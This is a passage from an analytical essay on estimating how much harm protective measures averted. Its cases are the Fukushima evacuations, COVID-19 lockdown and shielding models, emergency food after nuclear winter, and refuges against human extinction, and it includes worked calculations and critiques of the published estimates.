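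Counting deaths makes the evacuation look worse than counting years of life lost, because most of those who died were old and many were already ill. If each cancer death would have shortened a life by 15 years, the 280 cancer deaths would have taken 4,200 years of life. The 2,100 evacuation deaths took the same total if each person would otherwise have lived two more years. Whether the evacuation saved years of life on balance therefore depends on how much longer those people would have lived, which the official count does not show.

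### The case against relocation

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) judged the relocations after Chernobyl and Fukushima by comparing their cost with the life expectancy they saved. Their measure, the J-value, is the amount spent on a safety measure divided by the amount that would be reasonable for the life expectancy gained, based on what society normally spends. They concluded that relocation was unjustified for all 160,000 people who moved after Fukushima and for about 250,000 (75 percent) of the 335,000 who moved after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

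Most of these people would have lost little life expectancy by staying. South West Nuclear Hub's *J-Value Rating Service For Assessing Nuclear Safety Systems* says that 85,000 of the 116,000 people moved in the months after Chernobyl would have lost an average of three months. It compares this with the four and a half months that the average Londoner loses to air pollution. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but an average of three months could mean that one person in fifty loses twelve and a half years and everyone else loses nothing. Many people would pay a lot to avoid that risk, especially for their children.

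A high J-value also doesn't mean that relocation shortened lives overall, because a measure can save life and still cost too much. Showing that much of the relocation took more life than it saved requires evidence about deaths from the moves themselves. That evidence exists for Fukushima's nursing homes. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, examined three homes with 191 residents and 184 staff. The residents lost about 11,000 days of life in total, or 58 days each, because of the hurried evacuation. If everyone had stayed and received 100 millisieverts, twice the highest dose avoided in the UN estimate, residents and staff together would have lost 5,800 days. The averted share on those figures is −90 percent.

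### Frail patients and everyone else

A single figure for a whole town can hide a net loss of life among frail patients. Suppose that a release would give each of a town's 100,000 people a dose of 100 millisieverts if they stayed. Under the linear assumption, most of them would have a 0.5 percent risk of a fatal cancer from that dose. The risk for 1,000 frail patients would be a tenth as high, because few would live long enough to develop the cancer. Evacuation prevents 80 percent of the radiation deaths in both groups, but the move kills 5 percent of the frail patients and one in 2,000 of the others. All these inputs except the 0.5 percent cancer risk are invented.

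| | Frail patients | Everyone else | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Radiation deaths if all stay | 0.5 | 495 | 495.5 |
| Radiation deaths prevented | 0.4 | 396 | 396.4 |
| Deaths caused by the move | 50 | 49.5 | 99.5 |
| Net deaths averted | −49.6 | 346.5 | 296.9 |
| Averted share | about −9,900% | 70% | 60% |

The evacuation averts 60 percent of the town's deaths overall, but it kills 50 patients to prevent less than one death among them. Leaving the patients where they are raises the town's averted share to 70 percent. They need care, but if 500 staff stay with them, only about two more people eventually die of cancer. The patients' averted share of −9,900 percent is so extreme because their baseline is tiny. In such cases, the number of deaths is more useful than the percentage.

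### What officials knew in March 2011

The calculation treats the dose as known, but the officials who ordered the evacuation did not know how much radioactive material would escape. Three reactors were failing, instruments had lost power, and a much larger release was possible. Later that month, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst case for the prime minister in which people as far as 170 kilometres from the plant might have had to move. The wind also reduced the dose on land by blowing most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific. A decision made before the release has to be judged against the range of doses that seemed possible then, not only the dose that people actually avoided.

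This reply is strong for most residents, since waiting for certainty would have used up the time that makes evacuation effective. It is weaker for frail patients. Suppose that a much larger release would kill 30 percent of the patients who stayed, and that evacuation would prevent 80 percent of those deaths. If moving them kills 5 percent, the break-even probability p of the larger release is given by

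p × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.05

so p is about 21 percent. Officials would have needed to think a disaster of that size fairly likely before putting bedridden people on buses. If a well-prepared move kills only 0.5 percent, the break-even probability falls to about 2 percent.

The second figure supports another reply to the critics, that the deaths show the danger of a badly managed evacuation rather than of evacuation itself. The nursing homes provide some evidence for this. Across the five homes that Nomura and Gilmour studied, the change in the death rate ranged from a fall of about a quarter to nearly a threefold increase. Some of that spread is due to the small numbers of residents, and some is probably due to the care people received before, during and after the move. Murakami and colleagues also calculated that if the three homes had waited until 20 June to organise a careful move, residents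 and staff would have lost only 27 days of life in total to radiation in the meantime.

Aldrich and colleagues found in 1982 that a particularly effective strategy was to evacuate people within 2 miles before the release, evacuate the rest of the 10-mile zone afterwards, and have people from 10 to 25 miles away take shelter. According to Devanney, the US Environmental Protection Agency favours sheltering followed by deliberate relocation, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission urges rapid evacuation. Sheltering first gives a hospital time to find ambulances, staff and beds, but it works only if food, medicine and nurses can still get in. Around Fukushima, supplies ran short because drivers were afraid to enter the area.

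Officials were uncertain about the release when they ordered evacuations in the first two days. By late April 2011, the government had measurements of radiation on the ground and was using a projected dose of 20 millisieverts in the first year to decide which further areas to evacuate. From then on, officials could compare the dose people would avoid with the harm of keeping them away from home. The criticism by Waddington and colleagues is therefore much stronger against the years of relocation than against the initial orders.

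## Lockdowns and shielding during COVID-19

In an epidemic, people's behavior changes the size of the hazard, whereas evacuation does not change how much radioactive material a damaged reactor releases. Infected people can pass the disease on, so a measure that prevents one infection in March may prevent hundreds by May. The possible benefit is therefore very large, but it is hard to estimate how many people would have died without the measure, because a modest change in how fast the disease spreads can change the death toll many times over.

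In the spring of 2020, governments across Europe closed schools, banned public events and ordered people to stay at home. Almost every country took some measures, so modellers had no country without them to use as a baseline. They instead fitted an epidemic model to the recorded deaths, ran it again with the measures removed, and subtracted one death toll from the other.

### Three million deaths averted

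The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), which a team at Imperial College London published in *Nature*. It covers 11 countries with 375 million people and 128,928 reported deaths up to 4 May 2020.

The team worked backwards from deaths, because most countries were testing too few people for case counts to be reliable. In the model, people who die of the disease do so about 23 days after catching it on average, so today's deaths reflect infections from about three weeks ago. The growth of infections depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people to whom each infected person passes the virus. An April description of the model, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and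 colleagues, 2020), gives the equations. In simplified form they are:

deaths today = f × (past infections, weighted by the chance of dying after that many days)

infections today = S × R × (past infections, weighted by how infectious people are after that many days)

R = R0 × e^−(α1 + α2 + …)

f is the share of infections that kill, S is the share of the population still susceptible, and R0 is the value of R before any measures. Each α is the strength of one measure, such as closing schools, and enters the sum on the day the measure starts. The time delays and the average value of f come from earlier studies. Fitting the model means finding the values of R0 and the αs that best reproduce the recorded deaths in all the countries at once.

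In the fitted model, R fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, a drop of 82 percent. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. The team attributed most of the fall to lockdowns, which it estimated had cut R by 81 percent (range 75 to 87 percent).

The team calculated the baseline by keeping R at its starting value. On that assumption, the measures averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May (range 2.8 to 3.5 million). Adding the recorded deaths gives a baseline of about 3.2 million, so the estimated share of deaths averted is 96 percent. The figure spread quickly, and the Belgian state, according to *The coronavirus response*, an article on how governments used such models, relied on the study in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

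### What people would have done anyway

The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted assumes that nobody would have changed their behaviour without government measures. In the fitted model, about one infection in 100 was fatal, so the 3.2 million deaths projected without measures imply around 320 million infections. About 85 percent of the population would have caught the virus by mid-April, while people kept going to work, restaurants and football matches even as hospitals filled up.

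Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged this problem, calling the calculation without measures "illustrative only". They expected that R would have fallen to some extent anyway, so the calculation overestimates deaths. They also noted that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the death rate among the sick, which is an error in the other direction. They still considered the estimate plausible because it changed little when they varied the delay between infections and the delay between symptoms and death. These tests are useful, but they only vary assumptions about the disease and don't test the weakest assumption, which is about how people would have behaved without the measures.

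A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. It assumes 5.5 million people in the 11 countries had caught the virus by the time the measures took effect, 4 million of them in the previous six and a half days, the model's average time between catching the virus and passing it on. The table covers three more rounds of infection, since later infections would have caused few deaths by 4 May, and assumes one death per 100 infections.

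| Fall in R without government measures | R | Deaths without measures | Deaths averted by measures | Averted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2.4 million | 2.3 million | 95% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 510,000 | 400,000 | 79% |
| 70% | 1.14 | 200,000 | 95,000 | 47% |
| As large as with measures | 0.66 | 110,000 | 0 | 0% |

If people had halved transmission on their own, the measures would have saved less than a fifth as many lives as in the first row, but the averted share would still be 79 percent. The averted share in the gas example was only 15 percent, which made it far more sensitive to its baseline. When a measure averts nearly all the harm, the share can stay high despite a large error in the baseline, but the estimate of lives saved will be far off.

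The third row probably understates the benefit over a longer period. In May the epidemic is still growing with R at 1.14 but shrinking with R at 0.66, so the gap between the two death tolls would widen every week.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19* (Smith, Yates and Ashby, 2021) cites Apple's counts of phone requests for directions, which suggest that movement in England may have dropped by around 70 percent in the week before the first lockdown. People therefore appear to have changed their behaviour before the law required it, but the British government had advised them to do so at the start of that week. The counts also don't measure meetings at which someone could catch the virus.

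### Sweden and the last measure

Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, challenged a different part of the study, its conclusion that lockdown caused most of the reduction in transmission. They reran the original code and focused on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown.

The model gave each measure the same proportional effect in every country, except that the last measure each country introduced could have an additional effect specific to that country. That measure was lockdown in ten countries and a ban on public events in Sweden. The estimated reduction in R from banning public events was 71 percent in Sweden but averaged less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. It is hard to believe that such a ban was almost as effective as a lockdown in Sweden but had almost no effect in Denmark and Norway.

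Soltesz and colleagues suggested that the model attributes nearly all of the decline to whichever measure comes last. They tested this by changing the definitions of the Swedish measures. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the ban on public events. High schools and universities moved to online teaching while schools for younger children stayed open, which could count as a school closure or not. Depending on these choices, the last measure was the events ban, the school closure or the advice to keep a distance, and the model attributed most of the decline to it each time.

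Governments introduced their measures within days of each other, and deaths follow infections after a long and variable delay, so many combinations of effects fit the same death record. Statisticians call such effects "not identifiable" because the data can't determine their separate sizes. Soltesz and colleagues concluded that the Imperial team had mistaken its assumptions for findings.

Flaxman and five co-authors replied to Soltesz and colleagues in the same issue of *Nature*. They conceded that they should have been more explicit about the large special effect their model required for Sweden, and that the effects of different measures can't be separated within a single country. But they had set out to find what worked in most countries, and they considered one unusual country a poor test of that. Their estimates stayed consistent when they refitted the model leaving out one country at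 a time. In the simpler model that Soltesz and colleagues preferred for comparison, the results changed markedly depending on whether Sweden was included, but even that model gave a 76 percent probability that lockdown was the most effective measure.

They also tested the model on artificial epidemics that kept the real dates. In each one, a single measure cut transmission by an average of 59 percent and the others by about 5 percent. They added a hidden influence at a random date to represent spontaneous changes in behaviour. The model could still identify the strong measure.

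This is good evidence that the model would detect a large lockdown effect if there were one, but weaker evidence that it would not show one where none existed. In reality, people probably didn't become cautious at random dates, because the news that frightened the public also pushed governments to act. If people started staying at home in the same week as the order, a model that contains only the date of the order will count the effect of their caution as an effect of the order. The Imperial team accepted part of this point, writing that the test does not by itself prove the converse and that choosing between explanations would need further evidence.

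The dispute affects the estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted less than the 81 percent reduction in transmission credited to lockdown. The baseline removes every measure at once, so it doesn't matter how the model divides the credit among them. But the baseline also keeps R at 3.8 until almost everyone has caught the virus, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in Sweden. By the model's estimate, R fell below 1 there without a lockdown, and Flaxman and his co-authors attribute this partly to voluntary distancing.

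### Orders and voluntary caution

Modellers can allow for voluntary behaviour by including data on people's movements. In *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) compared an Imperial model that used only the measures, another that used only movement data, and a third model that combined the two. The estimated effects depended heavily on the choice of model. A model driven by movement can also fit the recorded deaths, and if people were already staying at home when the lockdown began, it leaves little of the decline to attribute to the lockdown.

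That doesn't show that lockdowns were useless. A lockdown works mainly by reducing movement, so including movement in the model can hide the lockdown's effect along with the effect of voluntary caution. The model without movement data tends to overestimate the lockdown's effect, and the combined model can underestimate it. Neither can determine why a particular person stayed at home.

Comparing places with different policies avoids some of this difficulty. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tried three methods on American data. One of them, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that introduced a measure with the change over the same period in places that had not. If people everywhere become more cautious, this affects both groups and cancels out. Methods without such a comparison tended to overestimate the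 measures' effects, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time.

*What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a study that compared eight countries with Sweden and South Korea, which had no mandatory stay-at-home orders or business closures. Growth in cases slowed significantly after some kind of intervention in nine of the ten countries, including Sweden and South Korea. After subtracting the effect of the milder measures, the researchers found no clear, significant benefit from the stricter ones in any country.

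The study is better evidence that milder measures did a lot than that strict ones did nothing. The effect of strict measures may be large even if it isn't statistically significant, especially with so few countries and with case counts that depend on testing. Selection bias is also possible, as with the people who reached cyclone shelters, because a government may avoid a lockdown when its epidemic is milder or its citizens already follow advice.

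Both teams in the *Nature* exchange accept that the measures reduced the spread of the virus, and the study that compared whole countries also found slower growth after the measures began. Both teams also accept that the deaths recorded by early May can't show how much each of the milder measures contributed, but they disagree about whether those deaths can show how much lockdown contributed. A policy-maker could therefore be fairly confident that intervening saved many lives in the spring of 2020, but much less confident about how many more a legal order to stay at home saved than strong advice would have.

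None of these models subtracts the harm the measures themselves caused, such as delays to other medical care, so k is zero in all of them.

### One week earlier

Britain's official inquiry into the pandemic considered the narrower question of how delaying the lockdown affected deaths. The government advised isolation and social distancing on 16 March 2020 and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, which accompanied its November 2025 report, concludes that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. It cites modelling in which England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, a news item from the British Medical Association, gives this as 48 percent of deaths in the first wave, which implies a total of about 48,000.

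The baseline here is the lockdown that really happened, so H0 is the recorded death toll and the unobserved quantity is H1, the toll with an earlier lockdown. This is a smaller step from reality than imagining no measures at all. The result depends mainly on how fast infections were growing in the week that an earlier lockdown would have removed. If the epidemic would have followed the same course after lockdown from a lower starting point, then

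A = 1 − 2^(−d/T)

where d is the number of days gained and T is the time in which infections double. With a doubling time of 3.2 days, acting seven days earlier averts 78 percent of deaths. With a doubling time of two weeks, it averts 29 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any harm that grows exponentially, possibly including some AI incidents.

The Inquiry's 48 percent corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.4 days, which is slow for the early epidemic, probably because people had already cut their contacts after the advice of 16 March. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found a larger effect from moving both the voluntary distancing and the lockdown a week earlier. It estimated 74 percent fewer confirmed cases in England by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths, with 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. Moving both measures two weeks earlier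 cut estimated cases by 93 percent. The 74 and 93 percent reductions both correspond to a doubling time of about 3.6 days, as one would expect before anyone had tried to slow the epidemic.

The two estimates are therefore compatible. The 23,000 is roughly the number of deaths from giving advice for a week before giving orders, and the 34,000 is the number from doing everything a week late. The Inquiry suggests that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

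According to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), a GB News report, the estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College. The source is probably *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), a study of England that Ferguson co-authored. Two critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, said that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Their criticism of the presentation is fair, since the Inquiry's summary states that there "would have been" 23,000 fewer deaths and gives no range. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, found that many modelling studies also did not report numerical effects with confidence intervals.

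An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) called the 48 percent figure "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. That average covers lockdowns that began at many stages of many epidemics, so it is a poor guide to how much one particular week in March mattered. If infections were doubling every week or faster, a seven-day delay would at least double the number of people carrying the virus when the lockdown started.

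The low average raises a more serious doubt about whether the order added much to the advice. If contacts had already fallen nearly to their lowest level by 20 March, an earlier order would have gained only a few days. People might also have obeyed less readily on 16 March, before they had seen how bad the epidemic was. The model's results depend on assumed answers to both questions.

Some of the 23,000 deaths may also have been postponed rather than averted. The count stops on 1 July 2020, and a person who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn, before vaccines were available.

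Delays in detecting infections made the decision harder. A patient who died in mid-March had typically caught the virus in late February. With infections doubling every three or four days, the number of new infections would have grown roughly a hundredfold between those dates. Officials who waited for an alarming death toll were therefore reacting to an epidemic far larger than the toll indicated. The Inquiry says that by 13 March it was clear there were several times more cases than officials had previously estimated.

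### Protecting only the vulnerable

Some critics of lockdowns proposed shielding instead. Older people and those with serious illnesses would avoid contact with others while the virus spread through the rest of the population. Once enough people had become immune, the epidemic would die down and the vulnerable could resume contact with others.

Smith and colleagues tested this idea in a model of an imaginary English city of a million people. Seven percent are at higher risk, and about a tenth of those live in care homes. Of those infected, the disease kills 5 percent of higher-risk people and 0.1 percent of everyone else. R0 is 3. Shielding ends when new cases fall below 60 per 100,000 people a week and does not restart.

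| Shielding | Deaths per 100,000 people | Averted share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 415 | – |
| 80% effective | 222 | 47% |
| Perfect | 88 | 79% |

Perfect shielding averts 79 percent of deaths because the higher-risk group, though small, accounts for about four-fifths of the deaths in an unrestrained epidemic. The remaining deaths are among people who don't shield, and in England they would have numbered nearly 50,000.

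In the model, perfect shielding averts 79 percent of deaths. When shielding loses a fifth of its effectiveness, it averts 47 percent, and deaths are more than 150 percent higher than with perfect shielding. Multiplying 79 percent by four-fifths would have predicted 63 percent.

Shielding prevents a smaller share of infections than of contacts because many people who avoid one exposure meet another later. Without shielding, about 94 percent of the city catches the virus, so an average person has about 3 × 0.94, or 2.8, contacts that would be enough to pass it on. The chance of escaping all of them is e^−2.8, or 6 percent. Cutting contacts by 80 percent reduces 2.8 to 0.56 and raises the chance of escaping to 57 percent. The other 43 percent still catch the virus, so the cut prevents only a little over half of the infections. This simple calculation gives about 240 deaths per 100,000, close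 to the 222 in the full model.

The same arithmetic shows why analysts should treat coverage and efficacy separately. If 60 percent of vulnerable people shielded perfectly and the other 40 percent did nothing, about 220 people per 100,000 would die, almost the same as if everyone cut their contacts by 80 percent. In surveys between May and July 2020, 58 to 63 percent of England's most vulnerable people followed the guidance to avoid contact completely. Many of the others presumably reduced their contacts without ending them. About three-quarters of the most vulnerable lived with other people, so perfect shielding would have required many healthy people to shield as well.

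Caution among lower-risk people causes a different problem. If they halve their contacts during the shielding phase, too few of them become immune, and a second wave reaches vulnerable people after shielding ends, raising deaths under perfect shielding from 88 to 300 per 100,000. This result depends heavily on the assumption that shielding never restarts, since a government that saw a second wave coming could have advised people to shield again. The direction of the effect still matters because voluntary caution can undermine a plan that relies on the virus spreading, even though it lowers deaths under a plan to suppress the virus.

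Nobody has tested the shielding model against a real city that followed the strategy. Smith and colleagues chose low death rates and assumed lasting immunity, both of which favour shielding. They also kept the death rates fixed, although even with perfect shielding the epidemic would have needed about ten times the available intensive care beds. Their baseline of 415 deaths per 100,000 shares a weakness with the 3.1 million figure: it assumes that nobody becomes more careful as deaths rise.

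Smith and colleagues conclude that shielding strategies would probably "have failed catastrophically in practice". Their model supports this if success means matching perfect shielding or keeping the hospital system working. But even imperfect shielding roughly halves deaths in the model compared with doing nothing. The main simulations do not include a lockdown, so they can't show how many more or fewer people would have died under one.

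## Emergency food and refuges in a global catastrophe

Analysts have estimated how far emergency food production could reduce a worldwide famine after a nuclear war, and how far refuges could reduce the risk of human extinction in a disaster that kills everyone outside a few shelters. Unlike modellers of COVID-19, they had no recorded deaths from such events to work from, and the most important numbers in both cases come from expert judgement.

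### Famine after a nuclear war

Cities burning in a nuclear war could send soot into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight and cool the planet for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would starve as a result. They put the output of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war.

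| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | India–Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States and allies–Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

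With 150 million tonnes of soot, the average temperature over cropland falls by almost 15°C and crop production falls by about 90 percent.

The last column is based on the assumptions that food trade between countries stops, stored food runs out in the first year, and people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. Another assumption is that each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Fewer people die this way than if food were shared equally, because in the worst winter an equal share in most countries would be too small to keep anyone alive for long.

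Stopping trade would cause hunger even in a year of normal harvests. By the same method, countries' own production could not feed about 350 million people, or 5 percent of the world's population. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where people make up some of the loss by eating grain meant for livestock. The estimate for that war therefore reflects the loss of trade as much as the effects of soot.

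### Closing the gap

Xia and colleagues left out most of what farmers, factories and governments might do in response. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, estimated how much such measures could add in the worst winter. Most of the team works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that researches and promotes emergency foods.

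Their program searches for the best use of the available food in each month for ten years. Its result is the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing. The table converts these results into averted shares, using the case with no trade and no adaptation as the baseline.

| Measures | Fed | Unfed | Averted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade, no adaptation | 15% | 85% | – |
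| No trade, less waste, some feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 71% | 16% |
| The same, with rationing of stored food | 37% | 63% | 26% |
| The same, with people always fed before livestock and biofuel plants | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| The same, with resilient foods | 68% | 32% | 62% |
| Trade, less waste, some feed and biofuel crops go to people | 52% | 48% | 44% |
| Trade, with rationing and people fed first | 69% | 31% | 64% |
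| Trade, with all of these and resilient foods | 109% | 0% | 100% |

Resilient foods are foods whose production depends less on today's climate. The model includes cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas.

Without trade, the measures together add 53 percentage points to the share of people fed. Resilient foods account for only 17 of those points. The other 36 come from wasting less, rationing, and keeping grain from animals and biofuel plants. These steps require no new technology, but governments must be able to take grain from livestock farmers and withhold food from hungry people until the coldest years.

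Resilient foods and trade each help more when the other is available. Restoring trade raises the share of people who can eat by 18 percentage points without resilient foods and by 32 with them, because without trade, a country that grows more than it needs can't feed anyone else and its surplus is wasted. Measuring each effect separately and adding the two would predict that 86 percent of people could eat, but in the model there is enough food for everyone.

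Nigeria harvests late in the year and has small reserves, so in the model many Nigerians starve in the first six months, before resilient foods arrive. Without rationing, resilient foods add 11 points worldwide instead of 17. The size of the reserves is uncertain. If countries use only the stocks they normally draw on and keep their usual buffer, rationing brings the share of people fed to 28 percent instead of 37.

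### Measured and judged inputs

Some of the model's inputs are ordinary statistics, but the ones that separate famine from plenty are not.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Food production, feed use and stocks in 2020 | National statistics, less accurate for single countries than for the world |
| Calories a person needs | A standard recommendation |
| Fall in harvests | Climate and crop models |
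| Food waste falls from 24–29% to 6–10% of production | Judgement, based on an assumed tripling of food prices |
| Speed of converting paper mills and building protein factories | Engineering judgement, never tested on this scale |
| 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses | Engineering judgement, for an area about the size of Mexico |
| Food trade continues | Assumed to continue or to stop completely |
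| Public order, working banks, obedience to rationing | Assumed |

Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best-case response and call the share of people fed an upper limit on survival, because it leaves out deaths from the explosions, continued fighting, food riots, hoarding and economic collapse. They wanted to find out whether the world could produce enough food in principle, so it would be a mistake to use the 100 percent in the last row as a forecast.

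A forecast has to allow for some of these conditions failing. Suppose that rationing works, and that trade and resilient foods each have an even chance of success. If the two are independent, an average of 28 percent of people go unfed. If they succeed or fail together, the average falls to about 25 percent, but the chance of the worst of these outcomes, with 49 percent unfed, rises from one in four to one in two. The two are likely to be linked, because both depend on peace and working governments. Rivers and colleagues suggest another link, that countries able to produce more food would be more willing to export it.

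David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues (2022) used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn judgements of this kind into estimates of cost-effectiveness. They compared spending on resilient foods with spending on the safety of advanced AI, measuring both by their benefit to humanity's long-term future. One version took some of its inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other relied on the judgement of one of the paper's authors. In both versions, resilient foods were more cost-effective with over 80 percent confidence, even after the first $100 million of spending. The confidence was higher in the version based on the author's judgement.

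The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The two versions have the same structure, so an error in it would affect both. The reported confidence is the share of simulated runs in which resilient foods came out ahead, and those runs drew on opinions about events that have never happened. Denkenberger also works for ALLFED. The comparison helps show what somebody would have to believe to reject resilient foods, but it can't establish that the beliefs behind it are correct.

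### Would food reach the people who need it?

In all but the largest nuclear winters, the world might still produce enough food for everyone. Xia and colleagues calculate that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across the world. Without trade, the same amount of soot would leave 2.5 billion people unfed. A straight line between their results for 47 and 150 million tonnes suggests that total production would no longer be enough at about 84 million tonnes.

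Distribution probably matters more than production after a smaller war. A protein factory in Texas can't feed people in Somalia if the United States has banned food exports, and agreements to keep trade open might save more lives than such factories for the same money. Distribution already fails in peacetime. Between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, although the world produced more than enough food.

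The argument is much weaker for the worst winter, with 150 million tonnes of soot. Equal sharing would then give each person about 1,080 kilocalories a day, or 57 percent of the minimum that Xia and colleagues used. In the model by Rivers and colleagues, which also includes rationing of stored food, trade without resilient foods feeds only 69 percent of people, and resilient foods without trade feed only 68 percent.

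Food trade is also unlikely to continue as before, even if governments keep every port open, because exporters could have little to ship unless somebody has found a way to produce more food. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the trade network to estimate the effect of harvest failures in exporting countries. In the model, many importing countries lost 50 to 100 percent of their food imports. Russia and the United States are major exporters, and a nuclear winter would hit both especially hard.

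### Doubts about the famine itself

These estimates of the share of harm averted all start from a disputed baseline, and the main disagreement is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for philanthropists, lists several studies of the same war, in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. A 2007 study by Robock and colleagues found average cooling of 1.25°C. A 2018 study by Reisner and colleagues, from American national laboratories, found between 0 and 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. Cooling of 1.25°C could mean hunger for hundreds of millions of people, while the cooling Reisner and colleagues found might barely affect farming.

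Real fires provide only partial evidence for the nuclear winter models. Huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise higher, which supports one step of the models. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table and 1/7,500 of that in the largest. They also burned trees, and a bombed city of concrete and rubble may burn differently.

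The largest scenario also assumes that 4,400 weapons hit separate urban areas. An attacker might aim at missile silos and airfields instead, and American planners in the 1970s expected the Soviet Union to do so. Rivers and colleagues describe 150 million tonnes as a plausible worst case. Ruhl points out that Xia and colleagues gave no probability when they wrote that more than 5 billion people "could die".

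Other omissions make the baseline too low. The crop model does not include shortages of fuel and fertiliser, extra ultraviolet light from ozone loss, or radioactive contamination. Xia and colleagues also used only one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model. Some errors raise the baseline and others lower it, so no simple correction is available. It is better to calculate the averted share separately for each amount of soot. The 62 percent averted by adaptation without trade applies to the worst winter. In a mild one, rationing and better use of grain might avert most of the famine without any new factories.

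### From deaths to extinction

Emergency food would save people across the world, while a refuge would protect a small group in a disaster that may kill everyone else. If a bunker keeps 1,000 people alive while 8 billion die, it has averted about 0.00001 percent of the deaths. Refuges are meant to prevent human extinction, so analysts measure their benefit by how much they reduce its probability.

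Let E be the event that everyone outside the refuge dies, and let q be the chance that the people inside survive, given that E has happened. Survival here means living until the outside world is habitable again, with enough people to have children and rebuild. Without the refuge, humanity goes extinct whenever E happens. With it, humanity goes extinct only if E happens and the refuge fails too:

extinction risk without the refuge = Pr(E)

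extinction risk with the refuge = Pr(E) × (1 − q)

reduction in risk = Pr(E) × q

The averted share of extinction risk is therefore simply q.

The words "given that E has happened" are essential because whatever kills everyone outside a refuge may well kill the people inside it too. The table shows this with invented numbers for a bunker.

| Cause of E | Share of cases | Chance that the bunker survives |
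|---|---|---|
| A pandemic | 60% | 70% |
| A war or asteroid that ruins the surface for decades | 40% | 5% |

Here q is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44 percent. If the bunker would also survive 95 percent of lesser disasters that leave many people alive outside, and these are far more common, its survival rate across all disasters would be close to 95 percent. Using that figure for q would more than double the bunker's apparent benefit.

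A second bunker of the same design also adds less than it seems to, because it does little against the disasters that make the first one fail. If the two failed independently, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.56², or 69 percent. But both face the same catastrophe. If their failures are independent only within each row, the chance is 91 percent in a pandemic and 10 percent in the ruined world, for a weighted average of 58 percent.

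Engineers can put limits on q even though nobody can measure it. In a study of space settlements, Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, gives a rule that applies to any sealed refuge:

endurance = (stock − minimum stock) / net loss per year

A refuge lasts only as long as the supply that runs out first. A bunker with 12 years of food but three years of spare air filters lasts three years, which is too short for a ten-year nuclear winter. When a service fails, the people inside also have to detect the fault, isolate it and restore the service before the reserve runs out.

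Pr(E) is harder to estimate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a median probability of about 0.07 percent that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100, while specialists in nuclear risk gave about 0.55 percent. Neither group could test its answer against past extinctions, and success at predicting elections or oil prices may not carry over to predicting extinction.

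### When a refuge would help

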